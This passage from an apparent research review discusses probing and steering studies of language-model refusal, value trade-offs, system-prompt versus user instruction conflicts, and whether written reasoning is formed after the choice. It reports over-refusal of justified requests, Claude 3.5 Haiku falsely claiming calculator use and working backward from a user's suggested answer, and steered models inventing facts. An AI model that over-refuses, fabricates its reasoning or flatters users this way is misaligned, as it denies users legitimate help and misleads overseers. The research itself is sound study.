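We can tell the two routes apart by measuring the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found it. If an alarming word raises this signal and then the refusal signal, the model has misclassified the request as harmful. If only the refusal signal rises, the word has triggered refusal without changing the model's assessment of harm. This second route seems to exist in Llama-2, which refused some harmless requests despite their low harmfulness scores. It is plausible in other models too, since *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026)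 also finds that a multilingual model represents harm and refusal in nearly perpendicular directions.

### Why a harm detector is not yet a weigher

Even if a model's refusals responded only to harm, this would not show that it weighs harm against benefit. None of the experiments above changed how useful an answer would be. Zhang and colleagues kept the purpose of the request nearly constant when they replaced a word. In the bleach case, the researchers removed Haiku's representation of the danger but left the value of the advertisement unchanged. Haiku could have refused simply because the danger passed a fixed level.

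Some other studies do vary the reasons for answering or declining, although they measure only behaviour. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess? (2025)* does this for questions that a model might get wrong, by presenting the same question at different levels of risk. If a model is right with probability $p$, a correct answer is worth $G$, a wrong one costs $L$ and declining is worth nothing, it should answer when

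$$pG - (1-p)L > 0$$

For example, a model that is 70% sure should answer if $G$ and $L$ are both 1, since the expected value is 0.4. If $L$, the penalty for an error, rises to 4, the expected value is −0.5 and the model should decline. The study found irrational decisions at both high and low risk. This suggests that models often fail to adjust to the stakes, but it doesn't show how they treat harmful requests.

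*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers excluded it from their analysis. On a task about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. The order of the options does not change the harm or the benefit, and the gamble's expected value did not explain the refusals. However, a safety filter may have produced them, in which case they are weak evidence about the model itself.

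*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) asked five models to design experiments that might harm other AI systems, if such systems can be harmed, and varied the purpose of the request, among other things. Some of these experiments gave an AI system an impossible task. The models refused or added protections in 3% of cases when the aim was to measure cheating, 33% when it was to measure emotional instability, and 43% when the user was merely curious to watch the system spiral.

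The models were thus most reluctant when the experiment had the least scientific value, as we would expect if they weighed benefit against harm. But an experiment to detect emotional instability also sounds more distressing than one to detect cheating, so apparent harm changed along with the purpose. Stating a worthwhile purpose also didn't always make the models less cautious. They added more protections when the user described the work as AI welfare research than when the user gave no reason, perhaps because the word "welfare" drew attention to the possible harm.

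Pattison and colleagues come closest to testing reasons for complying with a doubtful request. They wrote 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. In most, the rule was unjust, came from an illegitimate authority, was applied unfairly or had a justified exception. They removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule or where there was a separate reason to refuse. Across 18 model configurations, the models still refused 75.4% of the requests where there was a good reason to break the rule.

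The models' replies engaged with the reason in 57.5% of cases. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models' refusals are decoupled from their ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate. That may be right, but a model that weighs reasons can also acknowledge one and still refuse because it gives that reason too little weight. The requests also differ in more than their benefit, since a justified exception adds a reason to help, while an illegitimate authority mostly removes a reason to refuse.

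Measuring activations could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could do this with the study's open-weight models from the Qwen 3.5 family, which Zhang and colleagues also used. They could compare the refusal signal before the reply with and without the sentence that gives the reason for breaking the rule. If the signal stayed the same, the reason would have had no effect on it, even if the model could discuss the reason well. If deleting the sentence strengthened the signal, the reason would have counted against refusing, but not enough to change the outcome. As with the hospital leaflet, the two versions would have to seem equally harmful.

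## Probes of conflicts between values and between instructions

The experiments on refusals found a signal for harm but no separate signal for the benefit of answering. In studies of value conflicts, researchers pick two considerations in advance, such as honesty and helpfulness, write requests that set them against each other, and train a probe to predict from the activations which one the response will favour. Others do the same with contradictory instructions, for example when a company tells the model in its system prompt to give a long answer and the user tells it to give a short one.

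Several kinds of information could let a probe predict which side of a conflict will win. Suppose a user asks how to knock down a wasp nest tonight without professional help. The activations might encode only the topic, which would be enough if the model nearly always helps with household jobs. They might encode the result, that the model is about to give instructions. Or they might encode a comparison, with separate values for how strongly the model favors helping and avoiding harm.

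Researchers can rule out the topic as an explanation by holding it fixed and looking at cases that end differently. To separate a comparison from its result, they have to change the reasons on only one side, as in the hospital leaflet test.

### Priority margins

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, wrote 379 requests like the one about the wasp nest, covering 16 pairs drawn from ten values. They used the system prompt to tell the model which value should come first, then reversed the order in a second version for the same request. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored how well each response preserved each of the two values, from 0 to 100. A response that scores 80 for helpfulness and 30 for harmlessness favors helpfulness by 50 points.

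Che and Wu give each value $i$ a set of weights $\lambda_i$, its loading, on a few directions that all the conflicts share. If the matrix $A$ picks out these directions and $\tilde h$ is the standardised activation, the "potential" $P_i$ of a value and the "priority margin" $m_{ij}$ between two values are

$$P_i = \lambda_i^{\top} A\tilde h, \qquad m_{ij} = P_i - P_j = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)^{\top} A\tilde h$$

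A positive margin predicts that the response will favour value $i$. To find the loadings, the researchers fit a separate probe for each pair of values, extract the directions these probes share, and then choose the loadings whose differences best reproduce the probes. For a pair they left out, they can then predict the outcome by subtracting one value's loading from the other's.

Their main results use a single shared direction, so $A\tilde h$ is just one number, $z$. With invented loadings of 0.5 for harmlessness, 0.3 for privacy and −0.8 for helpfulness, two different activations give:

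| | $z = 2$ | $z = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Potential of harmlessness | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Potential of privacy | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Potential of helpfulness | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Margin of harmlessness over helpfulness | 2.6 | −1.3 |
| Margin of privacy over helpfulness | 2.2 | −1.1 |
| Margin of harmlessness over privacy | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The last margin is the difference between the two above it, which is why it needs no examples of its own.

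With one shared direction, the potentials can't vary independently, although they look like rival options with different strengths. If a request becomes more dangerous and $z$ rises from 1 to 2, the potential of helpfulness falls from −0.8 to −1.6, even though an answer would be just as useful as before. So however well this version predicts outcomes, it can't show that a model holds two values at once or that each responds to its own reasons. It resembles the invented model in the first section that computes only one number, $3h - 2b$. A second shared direction would let the potentials vary separately, but adding one changed prediction accuracy by at most 0.017 in the two models where Che and Wu tried it.

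### Predicting the winner of an unseen conflict

Che and Wu tested value pairs that they had not used to fit the loadings. They scored the predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. They calculated it separately for each version of the priority instruction so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting the instruction. Averaged over pairs, the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5. When one of the two values was helpfulness or autonomy, the scores were close to those of probes trained on the tested pair. Scores were lower for pairs of protective values, such as privacy and fairness.

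These figures come from activations averaged over the whole response, so the probe could be detecting the result from text the model had already written. In some cases, a simple signal for whether the response was a refusal did nearly as well. The value probe's advantage over this signal was 0.15 in Qwen2.5-14B but only 0.04 in the 3B version, where the interval included zero.

The activations at the last token of the prompt are more informative about how the model gets to its answer. For this test, Che and Wu used labels from the tested pair to set the probe's scale, which makes the task easier. On three pairs in the Qwen models, the probes' AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that used only the words of the request and the priority instruction. On requests without a priority instruction, the probes' AUROC was 0.73 to 0.79, while the text classifier was close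 to chance.

The activations therefore contain more than the request's vocabulary. But the text classifier used only counts of words and pairs of adjacent words, which could capture little of a request's meaning. A stronger control would train the same probe on another model's activations as that model reads the request. In the maths problems that Zur and colleagues studied, a control of this kind accounted for most of the probe's success.

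### Steering along one axis

In the steering experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Che and Wu fixed the activation's component along the shared direction at a high or low level at every token and compared the outcomes on a scale from −100 to 100. On eight pairs, moving from the low to the high level shifted the outcome by an average of 42.8 points towards the intended value. Directions fitted to each pair shifted it by 59.0 points, and random directions by 3.2.

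This shows that the direction causally influences how the model trades off values. However, the composed directions for different pairs are fairly similar, apart from their sign. For each pair, the researchers took the main direction shared by the other fifteen pairs and used the loadings of the two values, such as honesty and privacy, only to decide which way to push along it.

In 86% of 90 combinations, a direction fitted to one conflict also moved the outcome of a different conflict by more than 10 points. The simplest explanation is that these directions control something general, such as how far the model goes along with what the user wants. This would also explain why the predictions worked best for pairs that include helpfulness or autonomy, since one side of those conflicts favours going along with the user and the other favours holding back. The directions can't be only a refusal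 signal, because removing the refusal direction left most of the predictive accuracy intact.

The composition failed where the data linked a value to few others. In the initial ten pairs, privacy was paired only with autonomy, and fairness only with helpfulness. From these pairs, Che and Wu predicted how privacy and fairness would relate to values they had not yet tested them against. They got the order wrong for honesty and privacy, and for fairness and privacy. When they repeatedly resampled the requests, the sign for honesty and privacy was wrong 88% of the time in Qwen2.5-14B and 85% in Mistral. Adding six pairs made the signs more reliable. For fairness and privacy, though, the directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral were almost perpendicular to the shared one, so even the correct sign would not have helped much.

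If the model compared internal strengths for each value, we would expect the ranking of privacy and honesty to follow from how each fares against a third value. The failures don't rule out such a comparison, because a single noisy link can give the wrong sign. Che and Wu say that identifying the model's own mechanism will take further causal tests.

One such test would use four versions of the request to vary separately how dangerous the wasp nest is and how useful it would be to remove it. If the model represents two separate strengths, changing the danger should shift the activations along one direction and changing the usefulness should shift them along another. If both changes affect only $z$, the model has either combined the two strengths by this layer or never represented them separately.

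### When moral probes disagree

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained separate probes for different moral theories, which avoids building a single axis into the method. Deontology judges an act by the rules it follows, and utilitarianism judges it by its consequences. The probes learned to predict the correct answers to questions from a benchmark with a separate set of scenarios for each theory. The researchers then looked for scenarios on which the two probes disagreed. If $p_d$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the two probes assign to the same answer, and a probe's confidence is $c = 2|p - 0.5|$, the conflict score is

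$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u)$$

If the deontology probe outputs 0.9 and the utilitarian probe outputs 0.2, the score is the difference between them (0.7) times the utilitarian probe's confidence (0.6), which is 0.42. If the utilitarian probe outputs 0.5 instead, its confidence is 0 and so is the score, because an output of 0.5 doesn't count as disagreement.

Xu and colleagues compared scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of this score. They had the model answer each one ten times and measured how much its choices varied. The choices varied more when the probes disagreed:

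| Model | Correlation ($r$) | 95% interval | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 | < 0.001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 | 0.014 |

A model that adds up support from two moral considerations would produce this pattern, because when the considerations point in opposite directions, the totals would be close and random sampling would determine the choice. But a correlation of 0.362 accounts for only about 13% of the variation, and it would probably have been lower if the comparison had included the scenarios in the middle.

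Xu and colleagues stress that there are also other explanations. A difficult or ambiguous scenario might confuse both the probes and the model, without any conflict between moral theories. In further checks after submitting the paper, they found that the probes' predictions often changed when they rephrased a scenario without changing its meaning, so the probes depend partly on the benchmark's wording. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred the first or the second option listed, but didn't improve its moral accuracy.

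Another of their findings makes the conflict score hard to interpret. When they applied a probe for one theory to scenarios written for another, it often did badly but stayed highly confident. A probe for commonsense morality got 51% on questions about justice, close to guessing. When two confident probes disagree, the reason may therefore just be that one of them is unreliable on that kind of scenario. They measured this unreliability about two thirds of the way through the network and the conflict scores closer to the end. The problem may be smaller there, but there is no particular reason to expect so.

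The researchers suggest controlling for difficulty with measures such as the gap between the logits of the two answers. This could remove a real effect along with the false one, since an internal conflict would make choices inconsistent by narrowing that gap. It might be better to check whether disagreements between pairs of probes unrelated to morality predict inconsistent choices equally well. If they do, the score reflects how difficult the text is. If not, the next step would be to add a fact that matters under only one theory, such as a promise the person would have to break. Only the deontology probe's output should then change, and the choices should shift with it.

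### Whether steering a value changes decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a representation of a value influences decisions. They had GPT-4o write 400 sentences about each of ten values, including equality, curiosity and patriotism, and 400 unrelated sentences. They then trained probes on explanations of these sentences, using GPT-4o's rating of how relevant each word was to the value. In six open-weight models, the probes also responded to stories that illustrated the value without naming it, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary. Each probe generally responded more to texts about its own value than to texts about the others.

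The team next used the probes' directions to steer the models as they chose between two actions, one of which reflected the value in question. Adding the value's direction made the models choose that action more often, and subtracting it made them choose it less often. In one example, a student has a friend whose country has hostile relations with the student's own, and the friend wants to talk about politics over dinner. Llama-3-8B normally chose to discuss the conflict while acknowledging both perspectives. With strong steering towards patriotism, it chose to change the subject and emphasise the good sides of the student's country.

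Steering had a similar effect when the models judged whether a story was related to a value, but almost none when they judged abstract descriptions of the value. Zhang, Kang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors in the network. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the models were already nearly certain about the descriptions. For the stories and decisions, the team had removed cases in which the model strongly favoured one answer. Steering is most effective when two answers are nearly tied, as with Maar and colleagues' questions about animals.

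These experiments support the second test, since changing the activations changed the decisions. But the probes learned to detect whether a text is about a value, and a text can be about courage without recommending it. In one story, a scientist kept going "not by courage, but by a towering, unshakeable ego". Qwen3-8B correctly classified the story as unrelated to courage as a human value, but after steering it classified the story as related, citing the contrast between courage and ego. In this case, steering seems to have made the topic more prominent without making the model value courage more.

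A topic that the model represents strongly could still change its decision. If that topic is patriotism, the option that mentions the nation may become more likely simply because its words fit. One could test this by offering two options that both mention the nation, one that serves it and one that betrays it. A direction that represents only the topic should favour neither.

The measure of decisions has weaknesses too. The team's instructions for generating dilemmas put the action that reflects the value first, as option A. Unless the researchers changed the order afterwards, a vector that made the model favour the letter A would look like one that made it favour the value. This is plausible because steering did shift the preference for a position in the study by Xu and colleagues. The letter a model gives can also contradict the decision it supports in its explanation. When steered away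 from satiety, Llama-3-8B gave the letter for declining a free dessert and then gave reasons for accepting it.

A representation of a value also doesn't determine how much weight the model gives that value. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied only behaviour and found that ten models ranked values differently in a questionnaire than in concrete dilemmas. All ten, for example, ranked tradition and benevolence higher in the dilemmas.

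### The same effect from rival moral theories

Researchers usually take a change in behaviour after steering as evidence for the value that the vector is named after. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) tested this assumption by comparing a vector for Kantian deontology with one for utilitarianism. They built each vector from the difference between an instruction to apply the theory and a neutral instruction. They then steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and had another model score how far each response applied each theory, from 0 to 1.

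Instructing the models raised the score for the requested theory and lowered the other, moving the two apart by 0.75 to 1 point. The vectors did not have this effect. In the main experiment, replacing a theory's vector with its rival's changed that theory's score by less than a twelfth of a point on average. The two vectors sometimes produced identical responses.

We can write the Kantian vector as $s + d$ and the utilitarian one as $s - d$, where $s$ is what they share and $d$ is what separates them. Only 5 to 8% of each vector's squared length came from $d$, so the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part, $s$, was similar to the vector for an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical theory. Both vectors therefore mostly encoded the request to reason ethically, and very little about which theory to use.

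Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way, and these did move responses in opposite directions, so the problem isn't with steering in general. Pushing along $d$ alone also partly separated the two theories. At higher strengths, it recovered 25% to 40% of the effect of an instruction before text quality declined.

The comparison with a rival would also be a good control for the other studies. A random vector, the usual control, can show that an effect is specific to the chosen direction, but not that the direction represents the value it is named after. For the dilemmas about patriotism, the stricter control would mean also steering the model with the vectors for equality or curiosity. Che and Wu's data already include a version of this control, and their directions mostly fail it, because a direction from one conflict usually worked on the others.

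Xu and Sun also replaced the activations at the last prompt token, in every layer, with those from a run in which the model had been told to apply one of the theories. This reproduced the probabilities for the first word of the reply, but at most a tenth of the instruction's effect on the rest. The model evidently goes back to the instruction while it writes, much as most open-weight models go back to the first line of a couplet to find a rhyme. Most probes for conflicts read the last prompt token, so they would miss a comparison between two values that takes place later, while the model is writing.

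### System prompts, users and social rank

Companies that build products on a language model put their instructions in the system prompt. Developers intend these instructions to override the user's, but models often don't follow this order. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B when the system prompt and the user contradict each other. In one example, the system prompt requires at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five.

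Zeng compared these conflicts with others in which both instructions were in the user's message but differed in social standing. For example, one might come from a chief executive and the other from an intern, or one might have the support of 90% of professionals. With variations in wording, this gave 120,000 prompts. Zeng then used a linear probe at the prompt's last token to predict whether the response would follow the instruction with higher standing, the other instruction, or neither.

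The probe's accuracy rose quickly and levelled off at about layer 10 of 32, and its AUC was above 0.89 for every type of conflict. Zeng concludes that the model forms a representation of its decision early on.

This conclusion needs a stronger baseline, because the AUC pools all three outcomes and some outcomes are much more common than others. If one outcome occurred in 80% of cases and the other two in 10% each, a classifier that ignored the prompt and always predicted those frequencies would get a pooled AUC of 0.85. A probe could do better still by recognising the kind of instruction if, for example, the model usually follows the user on language but not on word counts. An AUC of 0.89 could therefore come largely from recognising the kind of instruction.

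Zeng also compared the directions that the probes had learned. The directions for the three kinds of social standing were similar, while the direction for conflicts between system prompts and users was almost perpendicular to all three. This fits the model's behaviour, since the model usually follows the instruction with the higher social standing but seldom follows the system prompt. The result suggests that the model has no general signal for "the more important instruction wins". However, a later study of the same model showed that two accurate probes can have perpendicular directions even when they predict the same thing.

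### Whether detecting a conflict leads to resolving it

A further analysis looked at how each instruction affects the first word of the response. Zeng calculated how much the information that attention brought over from each instruction raised or lowered the logit of the word the model chose. If $C_A$ is the total contribution of the higher-standing instruction and $C_B$ that of the other, their shares are

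$$S_A = \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_B}, \qquad S_B = \frac{C_B}{C_A + C_B}$$

For example, contributions of 3 and −1 give shares of 1.5 and −0.5. Zeng counts a conflict as detected if the shares have opposite signs, because one instruction then favours the chosen word and the other opposes it.

| | System prompt against user | Majority against minority |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict detected | 25.61% | 16.42% |
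| Higher-standing instruction wins a detected conflict | 10.92% | 71.74% |

The paper reports every figure as a percentage of all prompts, but 71.74% of all prompts can't be a subset of 16.42% of them. The second row is presumably a percentage of the detected conflicts only.

On this measure, the model detected conflicts between the system prompt and the user more often, but it rarely followed the system prompt when they occurred. Zeng describes this as a failure to resolve the conflict consistently in favour of the system prompt. A model that follows the user nine times out of ten has still resolved the conflict, though not in the way the developer wanted. Detecting a conflict and prioritising the right instruction are therefore separate abilities, and Llama-3.1-8B seems better at the first.

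How much of the first it has is uncertain, because the measure has two problems. It covers only the first word, which will often be the same whether the answer is four sentences long or ten. The formula can also give the wrong winner. If the system prompt contributes −3 to the chosen word and the user contributes 1, the total is −2, so the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The system prompt is then the winner, although it counted against the word the model chose.

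Zeng's steering experiment is also inconclusive. The model obeys a social majority much more readily than a system prompt, so Zeng tried to make it follow system prompts just as readily. Zeng subtracted the average activation for system prompt conflicts from the average for majority conflicts and added the difference to the model's activations. On a question about the capital of China, stronger steering shortened the answer when the system prompt asked for fewer than five words. But it also shortened the answer when the system prompt asked for at least 30 words and the user asked for fewer than five.

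In another test, the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, one requiring the word "like" at least ten times and the other at most once. The steered model used the word 20 times when the system prompt required it and 339 times when the user did. Zeng interprets this as the vector strengthening obedience to instructions regardless of who gives them. But many of the steered answers were repetitive or incoherent, and random vectors sometimes had an effect too, so the vector may simply have damaged the model's output.

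### A stricter test of who wins

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, addressed several of these problems. Their benchmark has 41 pairs of contradictory instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English, and a program checks which one the response follows. Each instruction is tested both in the system prompt and in the user's message, with the contradictory instruction in the other position. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt's instruction over the user's only 10% of the time.

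The most accurate probe predicted the winner with a balanced accuracy of 97%, where guessing gives 50%. With shuffled labels, the accuracy fell to chance. A classifier reached 80% when given only the pair of instructions, the phrasing of each and which way round they were. The activations therefore seem to add 17 percentage points to the accuracy possible from a description of the prompt. The advantage was 20 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 16 in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

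This is a much better control than Zeng's study had, but it probably still underestimates how well the prompt alone predicts the outcome. The classifier added separate effects for the pair and for the arrangement, so it could not learn that the effect of the arrangement depends on the pair. For example, a model might always answer in English when one instruction is to use English and the other is to use Chinese. It would then follow the system prompt only when the English instruction was there. A classifier with a separate entry for each combination would predict this perfectly, but one that adds the two effects would miss it unless the arrangement mattered in the same way for every other pair.

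The probe also doesn't seem to read a general signal for which instruction wins. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on one category of instructions in Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on another, its average accuracy was 50%, compared with 68% within a category. In gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 56% and 65%. If these models settled the conflict by comparing the authority of the two sources, we would expect the outcome to look similar whether the instructions concerned language or formatting.

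The team used three standard methods to find a direction that separates the two outcomes in Llama. All three worked reasonably well, but the directions they found had average cosine similarities of only 0.02 to 0.30. Steering with the most accurate direction raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6% on four selected conflicts, counting only coherent responses. Steering with an average of four less accurate probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

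Steering in both arrangements tests whether the direction promotes obedience to the system prompt or just a certain kind of output. When the conflict was between bulleted and numbered lists, or between opening with "Hello" and "Greetings", steering made the model follow the system prompt most of the time, whichever instruction it contained. When the conflict was between JSON and plain English, steering did this only if the system prompt asked for plain English. If the system prompt asked for JSON, the model kept answering in plain English as the user wanted, so the direction apparently promotes plain English no matter who asks for it. The conflict between past and present tense had the same one-sided result.

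So for two of the four conflicts, there is causal evidence of a signal that indicates whose instruction will prevail, which is roughly what the second test requires. But as in the studies of refusal, the method puts the two outcomes at opposite ends of one scale, so it can't show whether the model also represents the strength of each instruction separately.

These probes could also be detecting the position of the instructions. The user's instruction normally comes after the system prompt, so a model that follows the user may only be following the most recent instruction. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of behaviour in AI agents, separates these two possibilities. When both instructions were in the same message, their order largely determined which one some of the models followed. In tasks with tools and files, models were less likely to follow a policy that came first if it was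 a system message than if it was a labelled user message with the same text.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues partly control for this by also putting both instructions in the user's message. Moving the first instruction from there into the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often and Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less often. Gemma-4-31B would therefore be the better model for studying whether authority acts as a reason, although the team probed only Llama, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Researchers could train a probe for the strength of each instruction, then move only the first instruction into the system prompt. If the model compares the two, the strength of the first should rise and that of the second should stay about the same. Researchers could then gradually weaken the first instruction's representation, as suggested for "rabbit", to test whether the model follows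 whichever instruction is represented more strongly.

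## Whether the choice is made before the written reasoning

Most of the probes for value conflicts read the activations just before the model starts its response. Many models now write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. When such a model lists reasons for and against using a tool, the list may determine what it does, or the activations may already determine the choice before the list begins, in which case the list only justifies it.

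To test whether a model makes its choice before it writes out its reasoning, researchers train a probe to predict the eventual choice from the activations at the last token before the reasoning. They then steer along the probe's direction and check whether the choice and the written reasons change. If the new reasons support the new choice, the result doesn't show which changed first. Steering may have changed the choice, with the reasons following, or it may have changed the reasons, which then led to the new choice.

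### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered three arithmetic problems. The first required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation.

The second problem required cos(23423), which Haiku can't work out directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing. The method could have missed something, such as a preference for digits common in cosines.

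In the third problem, Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value needed to get 4. The graph shows that it worked backward from the user's answer to get this value, although its written solution started with the cosine. Features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted the digit 8.

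The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 isn't suspicious by itself. The interventions provide better evidence. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written steps consistently ended at the new one. When they changed the suggestion in the square root problem, Haiku still computed 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

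This is good evidence that an answer can shape the reasons written for it, but weaker evidence about how Haiku came to adopt that answer. The graphs don't show why Haiku attended to the suggestion, because they don't trace how attention is computed. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might be involved. If Haiku compared trusting the user with admitting that it couldn't do the sum, it probably did so in the part the graphs leave out.

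### Answers that a probe can predict

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a probe to look for early answers in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. The probe was applied to the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written any reasoning. The table gives the range of results across the five models.

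| Task | Probe's AUROC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by substituting wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes predicted the models' own answers, including wrong ones. Qwen 2.5 7B was right only 87% of the time on anachronisms, so a probe that detected just the correct answer could not have reached 1.000. The probes were least accurate on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most. Written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65% to 90%, which suggests this model works out many of its answers while writing.

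The researchers replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. Most answers stayed the same, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the model had formed them before writing the reasoning. However, the model could also have computed the answer again when it had to give one. Gemma 2 2B changed only 2% of its logical deduction answers, although the probe for that task was weak.

For the last column, GPT-5 minimally edited the model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the early signal was almost perfect, these edits changed more than half of each model's answers. The early signal is therefore better described as a leaning than as a final decision. A model's own reasoning presumably contradicts its leaning much less often than reasoning edited to do so.

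### Steering the choice and reading the new reasons

Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations at every token after the prompt. For all models and tasks, this changed more answers than adding random perpendicular vectors of the same length did. The random vectors also changed answers, at a rate that tended to level off at around 50%, as expected from a model that can no longer do the task and guesses.

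In one case, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi as implausible. Under steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In a sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering, a language model acting as judge found only 47 like this, with false premises that supported the answer. It found 40 with true premises that didn't support the answer and 108 with false premises that didn't support it. It mistakenly classed the remaining 5 as sound.

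The 40 cases with true premises matter most for whether the choice comes before the written reasoning. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest. Cox and colleagues argue that the steering must have changed the answer without going through the reasoning. But they were still steering when the model wrote its answer, so they may have pushed it towards "no" at that point. They acknowledge this and suggest testing it by stopping the steering before the final answer.

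Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar experiment on actions. They studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as the models chose whether to call a tool, such as a function that looks up the weather. Before the first token of reasoning, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on two benchmarks. With the strongest steering they used, the following shares of choices changed:

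| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices. They are a stricter control than random vectors because they also represent a decision.

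The written reasons often changed to fit the steered decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool available adjusted the volume, it normally explained that it couldn't play songs. Under steering, it noted that the tool only changes the volume, then set the volume to 100. Two language models sorted the new responses into categories and agreed on 58 of the 62 tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of those 58, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user intentions. In the other 5, it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering prevented a tool call, the model more often wrote long, hesitant reasoning. Asked to find a salon in Pleasanton, the steered model wrote that the user hadn't named the state, and asked for more details instead of searching.

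Steering was less effective when Qwen3-4B had to choose without reasoning. On When2Call, the strongest steering induced tool calls in 29% of cases without reasoning, compared with 62% with it, and prevented them in 18% compared with 49%. Part of the effect therefore seems to depend on the reasoning, because steering should work about as well without it if the reasoning merely justified a choice already made. However, longer responses may simply have given the steering more tokens to act on. Steering only at the last token of the prompt would test more cleanly whether the early signal determines what follows.

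### What the prompt alone gives away

A probe may predict a tool call from an obvious feature of the prompt, such as the absence of any tools in some When2Call requests. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also reports that tool calls can be decoded from hidden states across most layers and that steering can reverse them, but neither result shows that the model has weighed whether it needs the tool.

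*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies an assistant, Qwen3-8B, that follows a group conversation and must either speak up or stay silent. It compares the ordinary model, which reasons first, with a version fine-tuned to decide immediately. The study also includes a classifier that receives only the text.

| Model | Text only | Activations before reasoning or decision | Activations after reasoning |
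|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Decides immediately | 0.621 | 0.997 | – |

For the model that reasons first, the early probe's advantage over the text was well within the margin of error, so there is little evidence that the model had chosen before it began to reason. The near-perfect score for the other version shows that the probe can detect an early choice when there is one. The score of 0.976 after the reasoning is harder to interpret, because the probe may be detecting a conclusion the model has already written down.

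The content of the reasoning also had some influence. Without reasoning, the ordinary model spoke up on 98.9% of the occasions when it should have stayed silent. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect of cutting came from disrupting the format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning had a modest but statistically reliable effect, bringing the decisions closer to the originals.

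The tool-call results may differ from the interruption results because the tasks differ in difficulty. It is often obvious whether a tool fits a request, while deciding when to interrupt a conversation takes judgement. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The final answer could be decoded early on easy questions that mostly require recall, but the models showed signs of genuine reasoning on difficult questions with several steps.

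### How often reasoning overturns an early leaning

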